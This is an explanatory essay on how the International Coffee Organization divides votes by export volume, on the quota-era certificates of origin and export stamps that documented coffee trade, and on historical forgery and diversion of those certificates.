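# Certificates of Origin and Export Statistics as Evidence for Votes in Commodity Agreements

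## Why commodity votes needed proof of trade

A commodity agreement is a treaty that joins countries that export a raw material and countries that import it in one organisation, under a council of the members. Governments have concluded such treaties for wheat, sugar, tin, rubber, cocoa and coffee. Several tried to steady prices, either by limiting what each exporter could ship or by buying up stocks when the market was weak. Under the current coffee treaty, the organisation instead gathers statistics, publishes prices and gives governments a place to talk. Coffee has had seven agreements since 1962, and the International Coffee Organization, in London, administers the one now in force, the International Coffee Agreement 2007. A cocoa agreement is also in force, and in April 2026 the European Parliament backed amendments that give it an indefinite term, according to News Ghana's *EU Parliament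 Backs Cocoa Deal Promising Living Income for Farmers* (2026).

Coffee made up 27.9% of Ethiopia's merchandise exports in 2024 and 19.5% of Burundi's, according to UN Food and Agriculture Organization figures reported in EFA News' *UN: World Coffee Day established*. A government whose exports depend this heavily on coffee wants a say in any body that can affect the coffee trade.

The International Coffee Organization gives its exporting and importing members equal blocks of votes and divides most of each block in proportion to trade. If each country had one vote, the exporters could always outvote the importers. *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2025/26* (2025), which covers October 2025 to September 2026, lists 42 exporting members and only seven importing members, because the European Union counts as one. Zimbabwe, which exported an average of 1,421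 bags a year, would have the same vote as Brazil, which exported 42.7 million. Neither Brazil nor the importers would have much reason to remain members.

### The formula in Article 12

The treaty text, which the UK's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *International Coffee Agreement 2007* (2019), sets out the division in Article 12. Exporting members together hold 1,000 votes and importing members together hold another 1,000. Each member has five basic votes, however little it trades. The members of each category then share the rest in proportion to the average volume of their exports (or imports) over the preceding four calendar years. No member may hold two-thirds or more of the votes in its category, and there are no fractional votes. Leaving the ceiling and the rounding aside, for a category with *n* members:

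votes = 5 + (1,000 − 5*n*) × trade share

A member's trade share is its exports, or for an importing member its imports, as a percentage of the total for all members in its category. The council calculates this share from average trade over a reference period, which for 2025/26 was 2021 to 2024. EFA News lists the United States and the EU as the largest importers in 2024, but the United States is not a member, so its purchases are left out of the import shares. Members' sales to the United States still count toward their export shares because Article 12 counts exports "to all destinations".

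With 42 exporting members, basic votes take up 210, leaving 790 to be shared in proportion to trade. An exporter with a 10% trade share would get 79 of those plus its five basic votes, for a total of 84. On the 2021–2024 figures, one proportional vote corresponds to about 133,000 bags of average yearly exports. A government that padded a single year's return would have to invent about 530,000 bags, nearly Ecuador's annual exports, to gain one vote, unless rounding helped it. The false year would stay in the average for four successive distributions, so the gain would last.

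Votes give a member influence over decisions and determine its share of the budget. The council first seeks consensus. If that fails, a decision needs at least 70% of the votes cast by exporting members and at least 70% of those cast by importing members. If every member votes, one with more than 300 of its category's 1,000 votes can therefore block a decision alone, as Brazil can with its 325 votes for 2025/26. Each member pays a share of the administrative budget equal to its share of all 2,000 votes, so each additional vote costs it one two-thousandth of the budget. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2020)583* (EU Monitor, 2020) describes the EU as the organisation's largest contributor.

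The successor treaty, the *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024), would keep the blocks of 1,000 votes, the basic votes and the ceiling, but members would share out half of the remaining votes by volume of trade and half by value. Contributions would depend on total trade, imports plus exports, instead of votes, with a minimum of 0.25% of the budget and no maximum. At present, the rule that keeps the EU under two-thirds of the importing votes also limits its contribution, and the new system would remove that limit. According to Global Coffee Report's *ICO drafts new International Coffee Agreement*, the stated aim of the new system was a fairer distribution of financial commitments.

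The 2022 agreement needs ratification by holders of two-thirds of the votes in each category. By March 2026, holders of 28.3% of the exporting votes and 15.2% of the importing votes had ratified it, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Decisions and Resolutions adopted at the 141st Session* (2026), and the EU had not yet signed. The International Coffee Organization's *Extension of the International Coffee Agreement 2007* (2025) keeps the older treaty, which bases votes on volume alone, in force until 1 February 2028 unless the new one takes effect first.

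### What the formula takes for granted

Article 12 starts from the average volume of a member's exports, on the assumption that someone can produce this figure. Five things have to be settled before anyone can produce it.

The 2007 agreement defines coffee as the beans and cherries of the coffee tree, whether parchment (the bean still in its inner skin), green or roasted, and includes ground, decaffeinated, liquid and soluble coffee. The 2022 text adds premixed coffee, the sachets of instant coffee with sugar or creamer. These definitions help only if trade records follow them, and the International Coffee Organization's *ICO conversion factors* (2026) warns that customs data sometimes lack the detail to separate soluble from premixed coffee or to show how much coffee a mixture contains. In doubtful cases the organisation counts the trade as soluble coffee, as it has in the past.

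A tonne of soluble (instant) coffee takes far more than a tonne of beans to make, so the agreement converts every form of coffee into its green bean equivalent, the corresponding weight of unroasted coffee. Roasted coffee counts at 1.19 times its net weight, soluble coffee at 2.6 times, parchment coffee at 0.80 and dried cherries at 0.50. The agreement then expresses the total in 60-kilogram bags, so a tonne of soluble coffee becomes about 43 bags. The factors are debatable, and those for roasted, liquid and soluble coffee date from the 1983 agreement, but changing them would shift few votes. When the organisation's secretariat simulated changes of up to 20% in the factors for soluble and premixed coffee, no exporting member gained or lost more than three votes. Raising the factor for roasted coffee by up to 6% changed no member's total by more than one vote. Green coffee, which needs no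 conversion, makes up about 89% of the trade.

Coffee is an easy case because people accept that a bag of cheap robusta and a bag of fine arabica count the same under the 2007 formula. It is much harder to decide how many memory chips should count as one processor.

The 2007 agreement does not define "export", so coffee might count when an agency certifies it, when the ship loads, when the exporting country's customs service clears it or when it lands. If a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter records it in one calendar year and the importer in the next. Averaging over four years hides most of these differences, but not those at the start and end of the reference period.

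It matters which country gets credit for an export. A trader may buy beans in one country and ship them from a neighbour's port. The neighbour's customs returns then show an export, although its farmers grew none of the beans. If the beans first entered the neighbour as an import, the later shipment is a re-export, meaning an export of goods that came from another country. Which country gets the credit can even decide whether a member votes as an exporter or an importer, since the 2007 agreement defines an exporting member as one whose exports exceed its imports. For the EU, it also matters whether coffee that moves from Germany to France counts as trade. The 2022 text includes shipments within the Union in both imports and exports, while Article 12 of the 2007 agreement has no such clause.

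Last, the other members have to accept the figure. Each year the organisation circulates a table of exports and imports, called the vote basis table. The International Coffee Organization's *Basis for the initial distribution of votes among exporting and importing Members* (2025) was circulated in July 2025, and its figures would stand if the members concerned did not object. A member that wanted a change had to request it by 1 September and name an official source. Members therefore accept the figures mostly by not objecting, which is fairly weak proof.

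### Who could vouch for the figure

Five parties see some part of the trade: the certifying agency, the customs services of the exporting and importing countries, the organisation's secretariat, and the private firms that buy, store and ship the coffee. The certifying agency is the national body that issues certificates of origin, which state where a consignment was produced. Each exporting member chooses its own agency, governmental or not, and the organisation approves it. What each party stands to gain or lose from a high export figure must largely be inferred from the rules.

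| Party | What it sees | What a high export figure brings | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying agency of the producing country | Papers for each consignment before it leaves | More votes for its government | A larger contribution; under quotas, less left to ship |
| Customs service of the exporting country | Goods leaving the territory | Revenue, where the government taxes exports | The same larger contribution |
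| Customs service of the importing country | Goods arriving, with a declared origin | No votes from the exporter's total | A larger contribution, if its own import figure rises too |
| Secretariat | Returns and certificates | Nothing | Quarrels with members, if the figure looks wrong |
| Private traders | Weights, prices and contracts | No votes | Export tax; under quotas, less left to ship |

The importing country's customs service is the best source of evidence. Exporters as a group and importers as a group each have a fixed total of 1,000 votes, so when one exporter gains votes, other exporters lose them and importers are unaffected. Customs officers in Hamburg or Yokohama see the goods and answer to a different government from the exporter's, and their country gains no votes by misstating where a cargo came from. They can still be wrong about origin, particularly when the coffee has changed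 ships or owners on the way.

The other exporters are the ones with a motive to challenge an inflated figure, but they see none of the cargo. Their motive is also weakened because a rival that claims too many votes pays part of their subscriptions. The smallest exporters may well care more about their subscriptions than their votes. By October 2025, 14 of the 42 exporting members had lost their votes through persistent arrears, though a government can fall behind for many reasons.

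Private traders probably have the most accurate weights, because the buyer pays for what the seller delivers and both check it. Their records are less reliable when both can profit from a false document, such as one that saves export tax or gets coffee past a quota. The council also could not publish traders' invoices, because Article 32 of the 2007 agreement forbids publishing information that might identify the operations of a person or company.

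To keep the secretariat neutral, its staff may not have a financial interest in the coffee industry or take instructions from any member. The secretariat works from documents and has no right under the agreement to inspect warehouses or ports. The council may require statistics from a member and ask for an explanation if the member does not provide them. If the data are missing for two years and the member has neither explained why nor asked for help, the council may "take initiatives" to get them.

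### Certificates that outlived the quotas

Coffee's certificates of origin came from the export quotas of the earlier agreements, which limited how much coffee each exporting member could sell to the importing members. Enforcing the quotas required someone at the port of arrival to identify whose allowance a shipment belonged to, so each consignment carried a certificate. For a time, the certificate also carried export stamps that showed how much of the quota the consignment used. Counting votes hardly requires a document for every consignment, because the votes depend on quantities of hundreds of thousands of bags.

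Coffee quotas lapsed in 1989 and were never restored. Daily Coffee News' *Landmark International Coffee Agreement 2022 Embraces Private Sector* (2022) calls what followed the "market period", driven mainly by private firms, and cites an estimate that five companies export nearly half of the world's coffee. Certificates of origin remained, but their purpose changed. Article 33 of the 2007 agreement still requires one for every export, to help collect trade statistics and to establish how much each exporting member has shipped.

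The change in the certificates' purpose also changed the incentives to misreport. Under a quota, a shipper gained from certificates that understated the amount of coffee or gave a false origin or destination, and customs officers in importing countries were supposed to turn away coffee without valid papers. Under the present formula, a higher figure gives a member more votes and a larger contribution to pay. The 2007 agreement does not require importing members to refuse uncertified coffee, but it asks them for accurate figures on re-exports. Only exporting members are responsible for the proper issue and use of certificates, and in exceptional cases the council may let an exporting member submit the data by another method.

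## Coffee certificates and export stamps while quotas were in force

The International Coffee Organization enforced its quotas by rationing export stamps, which had a face value in kilograms. Every certificate of origin for coffee bound for another member had to carry stamps matching the weight of the coffee, so a member with no stamps left had used up its quota.

The organisation's executive board approved the rules for this system on 31 July 1978, under the International Coffee Agreement 1976. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2436/79* (1979) reproduces them in an annex. It was issued by the Council of the European Communities, the body of ministers of the European Economic Community (the EU's forerunner), which had no connection with the International Coffee Council. The Community legislated because the coffee organisation had no officers in any port, so its certificates could stop a shipment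 only if national customs officers were legally required to ask for them. The regulation imposed that requirement in every Community country.

Because of market conditions, quotas were not in force when the 1976 agreement began, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation (EEC)* (1976). The Commission still wanted certificates, to provide reliable statistics on coffee exports. The Community therefore had one set of rules for quota periods and another for the periods between them, and the Commission fixed the date of each switch.

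The 1983 agreement kept this arrangement. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3761/83* (1983) covered quota periods, and *Council Regulation (EEC) No 678/87* (1987) covered suspensions. The coffee council brought quotas back in autumn 1987 (*Commission Regulation (EEC) No 2993/87*, 1987). *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 2067/89* of 11 July 1989 set the date for the last switch to the suspension rules.

### Stamps from London

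Under the 1978 rules, the organisation's executive director appointed a bank in each producing country to hold the stamps. The bank had to be independent of the certifying agency and the national coffee authority. At least 15 days before each half-year, the director deposited enough stamps to cover the country's export entitlement for that period, plus a reserve in case the entitlement rose. The bank could release stamps to the certifying agency only on the director's instructions, which set the amount for each quarter. If a country had no such bank, the director sent each quarter's stamps to the certifying agency or to another authority the country named.

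Each stamp had one code for the country and another for the coffee year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September. Members could not transfer stamps to each other. The stamps came in ten denominations, from 25 kg to 300,000 kg, each in its own colour.

The certificate already stated the weight of the coffee, and the 1978 rules do not record when or why the organisation first added stamps. The stamps were probably meant to enforce quotas, because each member could print as many certificates as it liked, whereas the stamps came from London. They were also used only where a quota applied. Certificates for coffee going to non-members had none, and when the council suspended quotas, agencies returned their stamps and went on issuing certificates.

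The stamps also gave the organisation a way to make members report on time, and it has no comparable means today. By the 15th of each month, a member had to report the total value of the stamps it had used the previous month. If it missed that deadline, or sent its copies of certificates late, the director could hold back 10% of its stamps for the next quarter. Exporters therefore had a commercial reason to want their government to send its statistics promptly. The director also deducted stamps for earlier certificates that had carried too few, for penalties and for unpaid levies.

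At the end of the coffee year, each producing member had until 30 October to account for its stamps and return any unused ones. The bank had 45 days to submit its own account, and an independent auditor then checked the organisation's stamp accounts before the executive board approved and published them. If the board cut entitlements mid-quarter, members had to surrender a matching number of stamps. A member whose exporters had already signed contracts for the coffee could instead deduct the cut from the next quarter's supply.

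### Form O and Form X at the port of shipment

The exporter first marked the bags with the parcel's own number, made up of a country code, a code for the grower or exporter and a serial number that restarted every October. In the rules' example, 27/1/17 is parcel 17 from exporter 1 in country 27, Burundi. The whole mark could not exceed 11 digits, so that the organisation could process it by machine.

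The certifying agency then filled in one of two certificates. Form O, for coffee going to another member, gave the country of production, the destination, the ship, the ports, the number of bags, the form of the coffee and the net weight. The agency fixed the stamps to the back, and either the agency or the customs service cancelled them to prevent reuse. The customs service put its seal on the certificate once it was satisfied that the coffee was about to leave.

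The original of Form O travelled with the shipping documents. Within 21 days of shipment, the agency sent a green copy to London with the bill of lading, the shipping company's receipt for the cargo. It sent these papers in batches of no more than 50 sets. Each batch had a covering note listing every certificate number and weight, and the agency sent a copy of the note by separate post. If a batch disappeared, the organisation would still know what had been in it.

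Form X covered coffee going to non-members. It carried no stamps and never expired. Instead of sending the original with the coffee, the issuing country sent it to London with the green copy, so nobody could present it to customs in a member country. The bags had to say "NON-MEMBER" in bold red letters. Without these precautions, a trader could have bought coffee outside the quota for a non-member market and then landed it in a member country.

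If a landlocked member such as Uganda found it impracticable to complete the papers before the coffee left its territory, an agency at the port of shipment could issue them with the executive director's agreement. The coffee still counted as the growing country's export, because the rules defined an export as coffee leaving the customs territory of the country where it grew.

The agency kept its records for at least four years. The director could ask for port and customs records, contracts and other commercial documents, and could set up a procedure to inspect them. The 1987 rules for suspensions still listed port and customs records but left out contracts and other commercial documents, the papers most likely to expose a false weight.

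### When Form O was valid

A customs service in an importing country could accept Form O only if it met all of these conditions:

- The country and year codes on the stamps matched the country and coffee year of issue.
- The destination on the certificate was a member.
- The certificate bore the word "ORIGINAL" and the seal of the producing country's customs service.
- The net weight at export was no more than 24 kg above the total value of the stamps.
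- The coffee was the same coffee that the certificate described when the agency issued it.
- No more than nine months had passed since the end of the calendar quarter of issue.
- Nobody had already completed Part B, the section for the importing side, and the organisation had not declared the certificate invalid.

Up to 24 kg of a consignment could go unstamped because the smallest stamp was worth 25 kg. A consignment of 399 kg, for example, needed stamps for only 375 kg. The remainder still counted against the quota, so a member gained nothing by leaving 24 kg unstamped on every certificate. Over 1,000 certificates, the remainders would total at most 24 tonnes, or 400 bags.

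How long a certificate remained valid depended on its date. Certificates dated 1 January and 31 March both lapsed on 31 December, so the first was valid for almost twelve months and the second for nine. If a certificate lapsed while the coffee was in a warehouse, the holder could apply for an extension, with a written declaration from the warehouse manager identifying the coffee and confirming how long it had been there. The executive director decided whether to grant the extension.

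The single-use condition depended on Part B. Once an officer had filled it in, a second shipment could not travel on the same paper.

The rules on stamps also determined which coffee year a shipment belonged to. A shipment was dated by the last customs stamp on its certificate or by its bill of lading, whichever came first, and the bill of lading could be dated no later than 5 October. Coffee that customs had cleared on 30 September could therefore be loaded a few days later and still count in the old coffee year.

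### Surrender on arrival

When the coffee reached another member, the importer handed the original certificate to the customs service. The officer entered the customs entry number, the place and the date in Part B, added the service's seal and kept the certificate. The importing member had to send it to London within 30 days of the end of the month. Members had to refuse coffee that arrived without a valid certificate, apart from samples and parcels of up to 60 kg.

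The organisation in London then held two papers with the same number for one consignment. The green copy came from the exporting side with its bill of lading, and the original came back from the importing side with a foreign officer's seal on it. The organisation could check the quota against both papers, the member's monthly stamp report and the bank's quarterly account. No paper in the present system gives it this much evidence on each consignment.

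The weight check mainly guarded against overweight parcels. An officer could admit a parcel up to 1% heavier than its certificate if it had no more bags than the certificate showed, but the rules set no limit on how much lighter a parcel could be. In either case, the officer had to write the true weight in Part B. This made sense under quotas, when the danger was too much coffee travelling on too few stamps. Someone padding export figures to win votes would instead certify more coffee than had left. The system would have caught that only if someone in London compared the weights in Part B with those on the green copies.

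An exporting member that sent its papers late risked losing 10% of its next stamps, but importing members faced no comparable penalty for late certificates, even though these were the more independent evidence.

### Coffee that changed hands on the way

Coffee often changes owner between ports, and one Form O could not cover two buyers in two countries. The holder could surrender it to a certifying agency, such as one in an importing country, and receive a Form T, or certificate of transit, for each part of the shipment. He could also leave the weight as a credit in a transit stamp account and draw on it later. The agency had to satisfy itself that the coffee was where the holder said it was, and the new certificates together could not cover more coffee than the old one.

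Form T carried transit stamps, which worked like export stamps but did not count against any quota. They bore the issuing country's code and an overprinted "T". The smallest covered 5 kg, so the tolerance was 4 kg. An agent in each importing country held a year's estimated supply and received more only when London had received the surrendered certificates, which gave the importing side some reason to send them in.

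Two other certificates covered coffee that left a country after arriving there. Form R was for re-exports, and Form RS was for re-shipments, meaning coffee that had stayed under customs control and had never entered the country's market. Neither carried stamps, so an exporting member could have called its own beans a re-export and shipped them without using any quota. To prevent this, an exporting member's agency could not issue Form R until it had proved to the executive director that the coffee had come from abroad. The proof had to include the original certificate from the import.

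If a cargo bound for a member went to a non-member instead, the holder gave up the certificate. The agency sent it to London with a note of the new destination and did not issue a replacement.

### Limits on coffee from non-members

Quotas would have had little effect if importing members had bought more coffee from countries outside the agreement, so Article 45 of the 1976 agreement required members to limit such purchases while quotas were in force. The limits totalled 509,999 bags a year, or about 30,600 tonnes. The limit was 175,883 bags for the Community, 121,860 for the United States, then a member of the agreement, and 99,578 for Spain, which had not yet joined the Community. West Germany's limit was only 6,381 bags.

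Each importing member enforced its own limit on coffee from non-members with transit stamps overprinted "NT". At the start of the coffee year, the executive director told the member's agency how many of these stamps it could use. Each shipment needed a Form T with "NON-MEMBER COFFEE" written across the top, and nobody could exchange that certificate for transit stamps to cover other coffee. The organisation could thus count imports of non-member coffee without having seen an export certificate for them.

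### An invented consignment

Suppose an exporting member has a quota of 1,500,000 kg for the quarter, or 25,000 bags. On 10 February one of its exporters ships 250 bags of green coffee, weighing 15,012 kg net, to the Netherlands. The agency issues Form O and attaches stamps for 15,000 kg to the back: one of 10,000 kg, one of 3,000 kg and two of 1,000 kg. The remaining 12 kg needs no stamp but counts against the quota. The certificate lapses on 31 December.

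The exporter also sends the Netherlands 2,010 kg of soluble coffee. This shipment needs its own Form O because a certificate could cover only one form of coffee. The 1978 rules counted soluble coffee at three times its net weight, so the green bean equivalent is 2,010 × 3.00 = 6,030 kg. The agency uses two stamps of 3,000 kg and one of 25 kg, which leaves 5 kg unstamped. At the present factor of 2.6, the same shipment would count as 5,226 kg, so exporting soluble coffee used about 15% more quota under the old factor.

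A third parcel, 6,000 kg of green coffee, goes to a non-member on Form X. It needs no stamps.

While a shipment of green coffee is at sea, its owner sells 100 of the 250 bags to a Swedish roaster. On 2 March he surrenders Form O to a certifying agency and asks for two certificates of transit (Forms T), one for 6,005 kg going to Sweden and one for 9,007 kg going to the Netherlands, 15,012 kg in all. The agency uses transit stamps for 6,005 kg and 9,005 kg and charges the remaining 2 kg to the owner's account. It then completes its part of Part B on Form O and sends the form to London. Swedish and Dutch customs each collect their Form T when the coffee clears.

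| Certificate | Green bean equivalent | Charge to the quota | Place in the trade statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form O, green coffee | 15,012 kg | 15,012 kg | Export to members |
| Form O, soluble coffee | 6,030 kg | 6,030 kg | Export to members |
| Form X, green coffee | 6,000 kg | None | Export to non-members |
| Form T, 100 bags | 6,005 kg | None | Import by Sweden |
| Form T, 150 bags | 9,007 kg | None | Import by the Netherlands |

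The member has used 21,042 kg of its quota but stamps for only 21,025 kg. Its exports are 27,042 kg, or about 451 bags, because they include the coffee on Form X. Adding up every certificate in London would give 42,054 kg, because the 15,012 kg of green coffee appears on both Form O and the two Forms T. Exports are therefore counted from Forms O and X only, by net weight in green bean equivalent, because the stamps leave out the remainders.

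Coffee counted as an import only when customs had cleared it for processing or consumption, so coffee in a customs warehouse had been recorded as an export but not yet as an import.

### What changed when quotas were suspended

Under the 1987 regulation, agencies stopped using stamps on the day the council suspended quotas and had 30 days to return any they had left. They still issued Forms O and X with the customs seal and sent a copy of each to London within 21 days, but the forms no longer had an expiry date. The rules no longer provided for Forms R, RS and T.

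Importing members no longer had to demand certificates, although they had to cooperate in collecting and checking any that arrived. The Community went further and required no certificates for coffee imports or exports. Exporting members had to make their exporters ask buyers to present the originals at customs. This arrangement was weak because buyers had nothing to gain from it. When customs received an original, the officer had to verify the quantity and, if he had weighed the coffee, record the weight.

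The threat of a smaller future quota replaced the stamps. If a member issued Form O for coffee it had not grown, the coffee council could deduct the same amount from that member's first annual quota once quotas returned. This penalty would mean little to a member that did not expect quotas to return.

### What votes rested on

Neither regulation mentions votes, so any effect of the certificates on votes had to come through the treaty.

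The *International Coffee Agreement 1976* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1976) could enter into force once governments representing at least 20 exporting and 10 importing members, holding 80% of the votes in their categories, had accepted it. An annex listed each member's votes for this purpose. The annex predates the board's approval of the quota-time rules by nearly two years, so the certificates created by those rules cannot have been its source. The negotiators may have based the votes on earlier exports, on quotas or on a bargain between the two.

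In 1981 the International Coffee Council needed the support of 58% of the members, holding at least 70% of the votes in each category, to extend the 1976 agreement. The council's *Extension of the International Coffee Agreement 1976* (1981) then made the extension depend on acceptance by members holding a majority of the votes in each category.

For later distributions of votes, the best clue is that the present treaty counts exports "to all destinations". Those words would probably be unnecessary unless an earlier formula, or a rival proposal, had counted only exports to importing members. This suggests that exporters' votes in the quota years were based on their sales to other members, which Form O recorded. The evidence is weak, however, and does not rule out votes in proportion to quotas.

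For most exporters, it may have made little difference whether votes were based on average exports to members or on average quotas. While quotas were in force, a member could not sell more to other members than its stamps allowed. If it sold its full quota every year, its average exports to members would equal its average quota, and either rule would give it much the same share of the votes. The rules would give different results for a member that regularly fell short of its quota, because votes based on quotas would count coffee it had never shipped. The results would also differ if the reference period included years without quotas.

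If votes did depend on exports to members, the stamps would have protected the vote count from false claims better than anything in the present system. A government that certified an imaginary cargo on Form O would have had to use real stamps, each worth the right to sell that much coffee in the members' market. The original certificate for that cargo would also have been missing from those returned. Form X lacked these protections because it used no quota and no foreign customs officer had to sign it. If the formula had counted exports to all destinations, the main evidence for sales certified on Form X would have been a bill of lading and the seal of the exporter's own customs service.

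Trade figures determined which group a member voted in, whatever rule divided the votes within each group. The 1983 agreement, as printed in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, 1983), classed members as exporters or importers by their trade balance in coffee, as the 2007 agreement does.

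## How coffee certificates were forged and misused

Quotas limited only what an exporting member could sell to other members. It could sell the rest of its coffee to non-members, but at lower prices, because so many exporters were unloading their surpluses there. A trader who brought this coffee into a member's market with convincing papers kept most of the price difference.

### The discount on sales to non-members

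According to the International Coffee Organization's own history, members of the first agreement accounted for some 95% of world coffee exports and around 90% of imports when it took effect in 1963. About a tenth of the import market was therefore outside the agreement. The early agreements also exempted certain "new markets" from the quotas, the largest of which was Japan.

Import statistics for 1971 show the size of the discount. Japan paid an average of 25 cents a pound for green coffee from Brazil, and the United States paid 41 cents. For Ugandan coffee, Japan paid 18 cents and the United States 38. The gap at the port of shipment was probably wider, because the Japanese figures include freight and insurance and the American ones do not, but Japan may have bought cheaper grades. Without adjustment for these differences, the prices left a margin of about $21 on a 60-kilogram bag from Brazil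 and $26 on one from Uganda.

For the 1980s, the only evidence is complaints. The Senate Finance Committee's *Enabling Legislation for the 1983 International Coffee Agreement* (1983) reprints a June 1983 article from the trade magazine *World Coffee & Tea*, which interviewed Latin American exporters. The head of a Honduran firm expected a crop of about 1.5 million bags against a quota of 750,000, and said Honduras had to sell to non-members "at almost any price". Costa Rica had about 2.07 million bags to export and a basic quota of 1.41 million. An exporter in Rio de Janeiro said Brazil got better prices than its competitors because it could tie coffee sales to the goods it bought from Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

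In a letter in the same Senate record, Sandler & Travis, a law firm arguing the importers' case, claimed that American consumers sometimes paid "three (300) hundred times" the free-market price. The figure is garbled, and the firm gave no prices to support even the lowest reading, three times that price. In July 1989, as the last quotas lapsed, the German trading house Bernhard Rothfos was still complaining that good coffee was being sold to non-members at heavy discounts, according to Global Coffee Report's *Information central*.

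Selling coffee cheaply to non-members was not fraud. In Article 2 of the 1983 agreement, exporting members promised not to adopt government measures that let non-members buy on better terms than members, allowing for normal trade practices. The law firm thought the discounts arguably broke this promise, but an exporter with a full warehouse could accept a low offer without any government measure. Honduras earned less on these sales than on sales within its quota. The extra profit went to whoever later got the coffee into a member's market.

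### Counterfeit certificates and stamps

Form O, the certificate for coffee going to another member, was easy to copy, but the export stamps were harder to copy. Under the rules that the Council of the European Communities reproduced in 1979, each member normally printed its own forms on plain white paper of at least 70 grams per square metre, and an appendix gave their measurements.

On 10 May 1983 the National Coffee Association, the American trade body, warned its members that forged certificates had covered some of the sales made in the names of two Philippine shippers. The warning came from the International Coffee Organization through the United States government. The Philippine authorities had confiscated the two firms' stocks of forged certificates and counterfeit stamps, but more coffee with false papers might still have been on its way. The bulletin did not include the quantity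 of coffee involved.

Buyers could check their certificates in three ways:

- On a genuine Philippine form, the line for the parcel's identification mark consisted of three, four and four dashes with strokes between them, apparently one dash for each of the 11 digits that the mark could have. The forgers had printed a row of dots.
- The counterfeit stamps had coarse perforations.
- If a buyer rubbed a genuine stamp with a fluorescent felt-tip pen, the word "cancelled" appeared several times across its face. A counterfeit did not react.

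After three days, on 13 May, the association told its members to stop using the pen test because United States Customs would not accept defaced stamps. An importer who had followed the first bulletin might have spoiled a valid certificate. Customs advised importers to bring doubtful papers to its local import specialist instead.

The bulletin also offered a better check that did no damage. A buyer could telex the organisation in London with eight details from the certificate, including its number, the net weight, the ship, the destination and the shipper's name. The organisation should already have had the certifying agency's green copy, or would have it soon. If the certificate was invented, there would be no matching copy. The check would fail if the forger had copied every detail from a real certificate. The organisation would then discover the duplication only when customs services sent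 in two originals with the same number.

A forger used none of the member's stamps and had no reason to send a green copy to London, so the member's recorded exports were too low unless the coffee had left under other documents. The yearly audit of stamps could not reveal this because counterfeit stamps never entered the accounts. The only trace was the original certificate that customs collected on arrival, and the coffee might well have been sold by the time that certificate reached London.

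### Genuine certificates for coffee grown elsewhere

An exporting member that could not fill its quota had unused stamps, and its neighbours might have more coffee than their own stamps covered. The member's certifying agency could put its spare stamps on a neighbour's beans and certify the beans as its own country's crop. Members fell short of their quotas by 2.5 million bags in 1969–70 and by 4.2 million in 1971–72, although much of the second shortfall came from large exporters that were holding coffee back to raise prices.

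Certifying foreign beans as home-grown is the most dangerous abuse for a voting system based on exports. The stamps are real, the green copy matches the original, and the coffee arrives at the stated weight. The certifying country's recorded exports are too high and the growing country's are too low, but the total for all exporters is correct, so nothing in the files in London would look wrong. To detect the abuse, someone would have to compare the certifying country's exports with its harvest, stocks and home consumption, and notice that it had shipped more than it could have grown. Nobody appears to have measured how often agencies certified foreign beans.

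Under the 1983 agreement, an exporting member that failed to declare in time that it could not fill its quota would have its quota cut the following year. Michael Smith, the Deputy United States Trade Representative, presented this to the Senate as a way to keep quotas realistic, and it should also have left fewer unused stamps. But it gave a member that expected to fall short a new reason to fill its quota with a neighboring country's coffee, since a full quota drew no penalty.

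Stamps were also valuable within a country. An Ecuadorian exporter told *World Coffee & Tea* that the country had about 15 coffee companies before the quota system and more than 40 by 1983, including what he called phantom cooperatives and phantom exporters. As their competitor, he had an interest in discrediting them. If he was right, firms with little or no coffee business were claiming part of the quota. That would have changed who profited from Ecuador's exports but not the recorded total.

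A trader could also misstate the origin to avoid using any quota. In *United States v. Gold Mountain Coffee, Ltd* (1984), a case in the U.S. Court of International Trade, the government alleged that three companies had imported Indonesian coffee labelled as Chinese. It sought forfeiture of the coffee and a penalty equal to its value, which it put at $4,961,673. China did not belong to the coffee organisation, so coffee from there would have used none of Indonesia's quota and would have counted instead against the American limit on purchases from non-members.

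If the allegation was true, Indonesia's exports to members were understated by the whole amount. At $1.34 a pound, the average value of the coffee that United States Customs seized around the same time, that amount would be about 28,000 bags, nearly a quarter of the yearly American limit on non-member coffee under the 1978 rules. The allegation was still unproven in December 1984, when the U.S. Court of International Trade noted that the companies had counterclaimed for damages.

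### Reused and stolen papers

A trader who used one certificate for two shipments could import the second without any stamps. This required either a customs officer who left Part B blank and handed the certificate back, or a convincing duplicate. The expiry date limited how long a trader could try this. None of the American cases from the 1980s described here is known to have involved reuse.

Someone could also have soaked the stamps off a used certificate and tried to remove the cancellation mark. The hidden word "cancelled" was probably a defence against this, since a solvent strong enough to remove the ink might also have made the word visible.

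If the reuse succeeded, London would hold one green copy and one original for two shipments. The exporter's recorded trade would be too low by the weight of the second shipment. The extra coffee would be discovered only if someone compared the importing country's customs statistics with the certificates.

Thieves could take genuine blank forms and stamps instead of forging them, and Sandler & Travis named stolen documents as one of the ways in which illicit coffee travelled. Theft was easier to detect than counterfeiting because the stamps came from the member's own allotment. The bank and the certifying agency would have fewer stamps than their accounts required, so the end-of-year reconciliation should have exposed the loss. If the thief sent no green copy, the certificate records would still understate the member's exports.

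### Tourist coffee

Traders used the name "tourist coffee" for coffee that an exporter declared for a non-member and that later turned up in a member's market. Sandler & Travis used it more broadly, to include any coffee that crossed borders on forged or stolen documents. Diversion often involved such documents because Form X could not be used to bring coffee into a member's port.

In the invented example in the previous section, a member shipped 6,000 kg of green coffee to a non-member on Form X. A trader could buy the parcel there, put it into new bags without the red "NON-MEMBER" mark and land it in West Germany with a forged Form O. At the 1971 price gap for Brazilian coffee, he would make about $2,100 before paying for freight and the forgery.

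London would then have two records of the same parcel. The Form X papers would show an export of 6,000 kg to a non-member, and the German customs service would send in an original Form O that had no green copy. The exporting member's total would still be correct at 27,042 kg, but its recorded exports to other members would be 21,042 kg, although all 27,042 kg had reached them.

Under the present formula, diversion would not change a member's votes. If votes in the quota years depended on exports to members, as seems possible, diversion would have reduced the exporter's votes.

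| Falsehood | Evidence in London | Exporter's recorded total |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit Form O and stamps | An original with no green copy | Too low, unless the coffee left on another paper |
| Genuine Form O for a neighbour's coffee | Nothing unusual | Too high for the certifying country, too low for the grower |
| Member's coffee labelled as a non-member's | An import from the non-member | Too low, unless the coffee left on Form X |
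| Reused Form O | One set of papers for two shipments | Too low |
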